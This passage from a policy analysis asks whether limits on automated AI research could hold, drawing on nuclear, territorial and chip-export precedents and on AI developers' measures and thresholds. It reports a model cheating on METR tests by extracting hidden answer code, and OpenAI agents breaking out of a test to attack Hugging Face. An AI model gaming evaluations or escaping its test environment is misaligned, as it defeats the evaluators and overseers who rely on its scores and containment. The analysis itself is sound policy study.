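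On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations to inspectors. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan on 22 June. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for more than four years, so a new enrichment level did not trigger the attack. Israel said it acted because Iran was moving toward building a weapon, although the US director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. The decision to attack depended on a judgement about Iran's intentions, which were much harder to check than its enrichment level.

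Military action also cut off much of the information that inspections had provided. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where the 60% uranium was. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. The United States and Israel began another, larger bombing campaign on 28 February 2026.

### "Weapons capability" and the line on Netanyahu's drawing

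Before the nuclear deal with Iran, some American senators and Israeli leaders wanted to stop the country from gaining a nuclear weapons "capability". President Barack Obama instead promised to prevent Iran from obtaining a weapon. A finished bomb is fairly easy to define, but Iran could assemble one in secret. "Capability" might mean enough enriched uranium for a bomb, the knowledge to build one, or only working centrifuges. By the last definition, Iran had gained the capability years earlier.

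In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, tried to make the limit clearer. At the United Nations, he held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line across it at the point where Iran would have enough 20% enriched uranium to make a weapon with a little more work. Analysts took this to mean about 240 kilograms in gas form. Over the next year Iran kept producing 20% uranium but converted part of it into material for reactor fuel, which kept its stock of gas below that amount.

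Iran had other reasons to do this, including a real need for fuel and hopes for a deal, so the threat may not have made the difference. If it did, the line worked as Schelling would have expected, because Iranian officials could tell how close they were to it and stop just short. They could also continue almost everything else, including installing more centrifuges. Iran could not have known as clearly where to stop if the threat had been against "capability".

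### How often states seize land in small pieces

Disputes over territory provide a much larger sample than arms control. *By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman, 2017) counts 112 times between 1918 and 2016 that a state seized land from another without consent, and only 13 times that publicly declared threats led a state to hand land over. Russia's annexation of Crimea is one of the seizures. Russia occupied the peninsula without first threatening to attack unless Ukraine gave it up, and gambled that Ukraine would not start a war over it.

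In an earlier dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) argued that red lines are most vulnerable where they contain gray areas. For territory, these were unclear borders and islands awkwardly placed between two countries, and two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 took place in such areas. Altman attributes this to a state's ability to gain more there without provoking a war. For the same reason, Maass's model predicts slices where the defender has little reason to fight.

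The pattern supports the worry about vague AI limits, but less strongly than one might conclude from the numbers, because it also matters how common gray areas are. If two-thirds of the places where states might have seized land were gray areas, then the same share of seizures would not show that states favored them. States also target disputed borders because both countries already want the land, and a clearer treaty might not have changed that.

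The comparison of 112 with 13 has a similar limitation. It counts successful threats but omits failed threats, private threats, and cases in which a state gave way before anyone threatened it. It shows that seizure was by far the more common way to gain land, but not that an attempt to seize land was more likely to succeed than a threat.

Most of these seizures were also single events, whereas salami tactics require a series. Altman's 2026 book examines 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued, and that states now more often take a small area and try to avoid war. Some miscalculated and started wars anyway. A government gradually approaching an AI ceiling could make the same mistake, particularly if it could not tell how its rival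 interpreted each step.

Land also differs from AI because one country's gain is another's immediate loss, whereas a laboratory that automates more of its research takes nothing from its rival right away.

### Agreements that caused little argument

Critics of AI arms control often draw their lessons from treaties that countries broke. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), by Dodge and Hochberg, cites as its main historical evidence Germany's rearmament in breach of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's treaty violations during the Cold War. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat in the same way while the United States obeys its own laws, and they want Washington to restrict China's access to chips instead of negotiating.

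The Soviet Union built an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk and denied it for years, which supports part of Dodge and Hochberg's argument. The accusation that it also broke the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests once seemed to fit the same pattern, but was probably wrong. The American reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty in 1985 suggests that a democracy with independent courts can also look for ways around a treaty, although Congress restrained the president, as we would expect from their argument.

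Violations and disputes also leave far more evidence than compliance. They produce accusations, memoranda and hearings, while a year in which both sides keep a limit may produce only a routine report. A historian who looks for disputes will therefore find a disproportionate number of failures. The four cases here have the same bias, so they can show how limits come under strain but not how often.

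Comparing different limits within one treaty reduces that problem, because the rivals and the politics are the same. The two countries argued for years over lasers and theatre defences under the ABM Treaty but had no comparable quarrel over the limit of 100 launchers. The United States finished its one permitted site and shut it down in 1976, and the Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow within the limit. It helped that launchers were large, fixed and visible to satellites. Keeping to the limit also meant giving up little, since the American site was expensive and not very effective. This case therefore doesn't show whether the limit would have held if 200 launchers had offered a reliable defence.

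Iran exceeded its limits when it saw more advantage in doing so, even though they were exact. Their precision did make it clear when each step happened and how large it was. Diplomats could point to July 2019 and January 2021, and inspectors could report the stockpile to the nearest kilogram. No outsider can date the first breach of the zero-yield standard, or even be sure that one occurred. A defender needs to know the date and size of each step to respond to the total change since a fixed starting point, and not just to the latest step.

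The exact numbers did not speed up the response, though. Governments had four years to agree on what to do between Iran's first enrichment of uranium to 60% and the strikes of 2025, and inspectors warned them regularly.

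## What AI developers' own measures and thresholds show

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, publish figures on how much of their own research is done by AI systems. These figures help show whether a laboratory would break a ban on automated AI research at a recognisable moment or gradually. The companies have also set limits for themselves, and their behaviour near those limits is some evidence of how a government might behave near an agreed limit.

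### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its Claude models. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without anyone's help.

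Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of August's work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic derived these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The models have to infer from these records whether a person directed a task closely or only supervised it, and they may miss decisions that researchers made in person. They could also consistently overstate or understate AI's contribution.

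The two published figures don't show how the share rose between them. Claude passed 10% in about April if the share rose by the same number of percentage points each month, or in about June if it grew by the same proportion each month. A government that had promised to respond at 10% would have needed monthly figures to know when to act.

The boundary between AL4 and AL5 depends on what counts as supervision. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked every action, and a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. These figures cover only safety monitoring, and researchers also supervise their own agents' work. But a laboratory could reduce that supervision to a very brief check and still report that nothing had reached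 AL5.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's data show rapid growth but no obvious date on which its agents became an "AI research intern." Until June 2026, the agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours might do a week's work or produce nothing useful.

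People still direct much of the work. Over the previous six months, someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

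A rise in planning by AI agents would be a better warning of automated research than a rise in code. OpenAI's chart might not show such a rise, because it measures output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and an agent could choose a laboratory's direction for the next year in one paragraph.

OpenAI publicly set the intern target in 2025, so it had a reason to announce success on time. Under a ban, it would have a reason to deny that it had automated anything, and the same data would support that denial, because people set the priorities and corrected most of the longer tasks.

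### Whether research has become faster

Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's milestone measures the speed of research. Researchers can delegate most of their work and still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a colleague to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI also warned that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' time.

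The strongest evidence on speed comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

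METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The doubling is recent and could still fade. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

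The result also depends on the method. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate is 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Other ways of analysing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, Lorica reports, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

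Employees with access to the company's most capable internal model gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, they said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because the staff answered quickly and a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the whole company. Narrow tests can show even larger gains. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* describes Claude rewriting AI training code to run 52 times as fast, up from 3 times in mid-2025.

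Whether the acceleration looks like a sudden break depends on which models an observer can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress, but that explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, and their scores helped raise the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier. A foreign government without spies or inspectors would have seen only the public models.

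Some specialists doubt that the finding means much. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post on the blog Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee, distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make more of it, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and develops its own successor. Iron tools, which helped people make more iron, are an example of weak recursion. The author sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. He also points out that METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, which people probably specified, and that Anthropic's research uses a great deal of computing power outside training.

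The objection concerns what a ban would forbid. The author supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but not a ban on using AI as a research tool. Companies disagree about where self-improvement begins. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some count any contribution AI makes to a better model, while others count only fully autonomous work. In December, a US think tank was still asking how to tell the two apart (Jackson, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*).

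### When Anthropic would have broken a ban

If the United States and China had banned automated AI research at the start of 2026, Anthropic might or might not have broken the ban by October, depending on which measure the governments had chosen.

| What the ban forbids | Anthropic's figures in 2026 | Broken? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writing most of the code | Over 80% of merged code | Yes |
| AI doing large parts of most research work | Over 90% at AL3 or above | Yes |
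| AI leading more than a quarter of the work | 26% at AL4 | Yes, by one percentage point |
| AI leading most of the work | 26% at AL4 | No |
| Progress at more than twice the earlier rate | 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method | Disputed |
| Any fully autonomous research | None at AL5 | No |

These all describe one company in one year. None of the changes required a public decision comparable to exploding a nuclear weapon, and each gave the company a better research tool. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, similarly describes automation as a growing delegation of research work, with full automation at the end.

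Even if the two governments agreed on the estimate of 1.9, they could still disagree about whether the limit on speed covers all the acceleration or only the part due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the rate to only about 1.7 by itself.

### Test scores that keep and break the same limit

A treaty could instead limit how well a model does on a test. METR publishes a "time horizon" for many models, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. Two governments might agree not to build any model with a time horizon above 100 hours.

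In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different values. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
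| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol is within the 100-hour limit if cheating counts as failure or is excluded, and over it if cheating counts as success. It is within a 24-hour limit only if cheating counts as failure. Each choice is defensible. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but finding the answer takes skill, and a government worried about losing control of AI might find that skill more alarming than good programming. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

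METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust, and Sol's highest score was more than 20 times its lowest. METR still concluded, from other test results and the long-term trend, that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It is easier to judge whether a model has reached a limit set at that extreme than one set at a lower level of capability, at least while models are still far from the extreme.

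Evaluators may also compare each model with the last one they accepted. METR had earlier called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, a "low-risk incremental improvement" over models similar to GPT-5. Even Sol's lowest value is about four times as long. Such comparisons save work and are reasonable when the older model was safe by a wide margin, but a long series of them could drift like the court decisions Volokh describes.

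Even when a model doesn't cheat, its score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects it to the test. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system works out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information in front of the model. If a treaty forbade scores above 80%, OpenAI could cite the first result to claim it had complied, and China could cite the second to allege a violation.

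The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing developers, because every model gets the same harness. For a treaty, the higher score matters if a system becomes dangerous only with better software around it, since its owner is free to use that software. The two governments could name a harness in the treaty, but a developer could then improve its systems in ways that tests with that harness don't measure.

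### How the companies' thresholds changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. All three frameworks cover AI research, but the companies have reworded their thresholds as AI has improved. The table gives shortened versions of these thresholds.

| Company | Earlier threshold | Later threshold |
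|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: fully automating an entry-level remote researcher's work, or dramatically accelerating progress | 2026: "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" |
| OpenAI | December 2023: conducting AI research fully autonomously | April 2025: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
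| Google DeepMind | May 2024: significantly accelerating AI research, for example by tripling the pace of improvement in methods | September 2025: AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI made its threshold more exact by adding a number, while Google DeepMind removed the number it had given as an example. Google DeepMind also has a separate threshold for AI that fully automates a research team's work. OpenAI has a second, lower threshold for AI that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

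A laboratory that doubled its pace of progress would be far below OpenAI's upper threshold and below Google DeepMind's earlier example. It might have crossed Google DeepMind's later threshold and Anthropic's, depending on what "substantially" and "dramatically" mean. The companies measure progress differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But three American companies with similar technology and many shared worries have set different thresholds.

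Anthropic made the largest change to what a developer does when a model reaches a threshold. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

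Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, The Next Web reported in June. The company wants a system in which laboratories in several countries could slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so. Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". On a critical reading, Anthropic removed its promise to stop as stopping became more likely. No outsider had the power to object, because Anthropic could rewrite the limit it had to obey.

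Both readings could be right. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in the month the pledge disappeared, so Anthropic was not yet close to fully automating it. The share then rose quickly. Holding back alone may have looked as pointless to Anthropic as it did to many students in the Magdeburg experiment.

### Disagreement over whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

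In February 2026 Anthropic also published a risk report that covered automated research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated.

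Anthropic's next report came in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A few days before METR published its review, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, in a filing quoted by Hyperdimensional. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold, thezvi reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

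The conditions for settling this dispute over interpretation were almost ideal. Anthropic had invited METR in, METR had seen confidential data, and McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own. They still couldn't give a single date for the crossing. METR's review appeared nearly four months after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, it made the equivalent of about seven months' progress at the old rate in that time. In a similar dispute, American and Chinese officials would have less information and more reason to distrust each other.

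Weaker evidence suggests that other companies are approaching similar points. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, OpenAI in November gave a model called Astra 6.2 a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, which would put it over the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds. The post also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill".

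### What OpenAI did about Astra

The clearest case of a company acting on a threshold is OpenAI's response to a model's cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for models that could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. On 7 August 2026, after preliminary evidence that the model Astra might have reached this level, OpenAI moved work on it into more secure research environments. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.

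OpenAI therefore acted more than three weeks before it was sure. A government that waited for certainty about a rival's AI would lose those weeks. Cyber ability is also easier to establish than the ability to automate research, because an attack on a test system either works or fails.

OpenAI still released Astra after the declaration, offering it to a limited set of organisations from 3 September. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI said it wouldn't develop a model further if the risk remained Critical after safeguards. The later version also allows development to continue if the safeguards are good enough.

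Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make biological or chemical weapons, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. In both cases, the company accepted extra costs and some limits on use, but kept the model. A capability ceiling would require a country to give up the model or never build it.

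In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said the pause didn't halt all research. OpenAI acted after harm had occurred, whereas a government observing a capability ceiling would have to stop before any had.

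The August restrictions shifted computing power to other models, a side effect that matters for any limit on a single kind of AI. In the following week, OpenAI cut the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2% and increased it for other models by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the cut. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total before the restrictions and that the total then fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power affected by new controls will naturally go to other uses.

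Some of those other uses could bring a country closer to the same ceiling. If a treaty stopped a laboratory from training one dangerous system, its researchers might use the idle chips to find more efficient training methods, which would make a later breakout faster. This could happen even if no one meant to evade the treaty, because idle chips are expensive and researchers have other ideas to try.

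Some leaders of these companies want outside limits. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while the company was announcing faster research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace during the weeks when METR was measuring his company's acceleration. Neither company had stopped trying to automate more of its research, though these statements may be sincere.

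### From companies to rival governments

Company records show that automated research can advance by creep. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their researchers better tools, the researchers delegated more work to those tools, and the companies' measures of automation rose. The records are much weaker evidence of salami tactics, because the companies weren't testing how much a foreign government would tolerate.

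The companies also choose what to publish. Drawing on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on research automation depends on patchy, voluntary releases. All the measures described here come from American companies. US law puts some pressure on them to be candid, since investors can sue a company that misleads them before a share sale, but a secret military laboratory would have no such obligation.

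More openness may be hard to obtain even from a willing country. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. An inspector who finds out why a laboratory has doubled its pace might learn how to do the same at home, whereas counting missile launchers doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better missile. The two governments could share only the final estimate, but each would then have to trust the other's evaluators.

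Anthropic's withdrawn pledge is evidence about a limit that one competitor sets for itself. A treaty could bind every laboratory in both countries, which would remove the company's stated reason for dropping the pledge. Governments can also fine laboratories or cut off their chip supply. But a government can leave a treaty, as the United States left the ABM Treaty, or redefine the threshold as its own laboratories approach it, as the companies have already done.

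## Limits stated in numbers: computing power, chips and draft agreements

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the word "dramatically", and reasonable people can disagree for months about what it means. A limit on chips or training compute avoids much of that argument because inspectors can count both. Since 2022, governments have used such proxies for capability to restrict exports of AI chips and decide which AI models need extra oversight, so there is some record of how companies respond.

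### Chips built to fit under a limit

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. A general rule followed on 7 October, covering any chip that had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both conditions, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

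A month after the October rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the company made a similar change to its newer H100 and called the result the H800. The H800's processing score was more than three times the limit, but its slower connection kept it legal. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

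In October 2023 the US government dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under the rule. It also began to consider performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area, so that companies couldn't get around the limit by selling a larger number of smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data exchange, gigabytes per second | When exports to China first needed a licence |
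|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | August 2022 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | April 2025 |

The H20 was much slower at calculation than the H100 but had faster memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. That August it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in January 2026 it began to consider applications for chips scoring up to 21,000. The limit had moved up as well as down, although the chips hadn't become any less useful to China.

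With the H800, Nvidia built the most valuable product it could just below the ceiling, as one would expect any competitor to do. This wasn't salami tactics, because Nvidia was selling what the rule allowed and not testing whether the government would enforce it. There was also no dispute about what the rule meant, since the H800 was clearly legal. The government's mistake was to choose a combination of numbers that left most of the chip's value intact.

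In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies against redesigning chips around the limit. If they did, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". It took her department 11 months to restrict the A800, and her successors more than a year to restrict the H20. The United States could still change its own export rules at any time, but it would need China's consent to change a limit set in an agreement between them.

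### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. None of these laws forbids training a larger model.

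The thresholds don't seem to have held developers back. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European threshold, but a shortage of chips explains this at least as well as the law does. There is no clear evidence of a developer keeping a model small to avoid these rules. A ban would give companies a much stronger reason to keep models small than a duty to file reports does, so Nvidia's chips are probably a better guide to how companies would behave under a ban.

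European officials use the threshold to choose which models to examine first, and can then use their judgement. They can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, a developer can argue that a model above it is not dangerous, and the European Commission can change the threshold. Courts can settle any disagreement, but the United States and China would have no such courts.

Such judgement is useful because training compute can fall while capability rises. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) rates GPT-5 as more capable, by about as much as the best models improve in a year. A limit set between the two models' training compute would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

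### How a fixed compute limit leaks

Suppose two governments limit training to L operations, and better methods divide the operations needed for a given capability by g each year. After t years, a training run at the limit does the work of

L × gᵗ

operations using today's methods. If g is 3, the same computation does the work of 9 times as much after two years and 27 times as much after three. If g is 6, it does the work of 36 and 216 times as much.

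The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts g between 2 and 6. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 from several estimates. The last column below shows how long it would be until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what now takes 10²⁶.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after two years | Gain after three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ |
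|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 8 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 | 27 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 | 216 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 | 216,000 | 1.1 years |

A treaty designed for the second row would fail badly in the fourth, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, partly because researchers have to infer efficiency from test scores. Ho and colleagues combined results for 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A single scale can also hide specialisation. Several Claude models did better on a programming test than their place on the scale predicted, and worse on a test involving images. A developer that concentrated on AI research could therefore improve at it faster than the average suggests.

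The rate at which methods improve may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, with its own finding that the gain for very small models could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Those models used around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred million times less than 10²⁴, so the lower rate can't simply be applied to a treaty. But if methods improve faster for large models than for small ones, a low limit would lose its effect more slowly than a high one.

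Progress is also uneven. The same paper attributes 72% of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. Governments that expected a steady tripling could see little change for two years and then a sudden leap.

Still, a limit weakened by efficiency gains is better than none for governments that want to slow AI down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the effective scale of training grows 15-fold a year without a limit on compute and threefold with one. Over three years, that is 3,375-fold versus 27-fold. This assumes that the limit wouldn't affect efficiency gains, but developers test some of their ideas in large training runs and might find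 fewer good ideas without those runs.

A fixed limit on computing power permits more capable systems each year as AI methods become more efficient, even if nobody breaks the rule and its wording doesn't change. This is a clear case of creep. A government could also exploit it deliberately by funding efficiency research, and its rival would have no violation to point to.

### The draft agreement's numbers

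*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three MIRI colleagues published in November 2025, proposes limiting both compute and research to address this problem. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't safely test for that, so in practice the agreement relies on its numerical limits.

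The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, because developers have already released many powerful models that anyone can copy and modify. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

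The limit of 10²⁴ is lower than the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and many other existing models. People could keep using those models but couldn't train new ones on the same scale. Unlike proposals for a ceiling at superintelligence, the draft therefore wouldn't leave most AI development free. Scher and his colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted to leave room for some improvement in methods. The same reasoning led Abecassis, one of the four, to favour earlier lines.

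Countries would also have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need around two years to reach 10²⁴. Ten such groups working together could do it in about ten weeks if they lost no time exchanging data. The draft forbids owners to link groups in this way, but inspectors would have to find the groups to enforce the ban.

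Efficiency gains also weaken limits on chips. If efficiency triples each year, a group of chips equal to 5.3 H100s could do after one year what 16 H100s do now, and after three years a single H100 could do more than that. MIRI says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers. At that rate, the limit would have to cover ordinary home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and his colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

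### The research ban and the people who interpret it

The draft therefore also restricts research into new methods that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to build it. The restrictions also cover research into training a model across many separate sites and into better designs and manufacturing for AI chips.

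These adverbs bring back the vagueness that the numbers were meant to remove. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to cut the compute it needs by about 5%. Few people would call that dramatic, but 23 such improvements would triple its efficiency. A government could use salami tactics against the research ban without ever exceeding a limit on training.

A permanent Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide what the ban means. It would sort restricted research into work allowed under supervision and work banned outright, answer questions about particular projects, and revise the definitions. A laboratory could ask for a ruling before it started work, which makes the division closer to a court than anything in MAIM.

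The division's parent body, the Coalition Technical Body, could revise the numerical limits. Its director-general could change them immediately if a delay would threaten security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first, the council would consist of only the United States and China, and either could veto any decision.

Thirty days is short enough to keep up with ordinary progress, since efficiency that triples in a year improves by about 9% in that time. The veto is a greater problem. Scher and his colleagues argue that it would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, since neither country could raise a limit alone. But as methods improve, an unchanged limit allows more capable AI every year. A government that wanted a looser ceiling would only have to block each reduction and wait. The draft could avoid this by lowering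 the limits automatically every year unless both governments agreed to keep them.

The council would also have to agree unanimously to approve a surprise inspection or declare that a country had broken the agreement, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own laboratories. Each could still gather its own intelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack the other's facilities on "credible evidence", with a review afterwards. In the hardest disputes between the two, enforcement would be very similar to MAIM.

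| Part of the draft | Effect on salami tactics | Effect on creep | Effect on interpretive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
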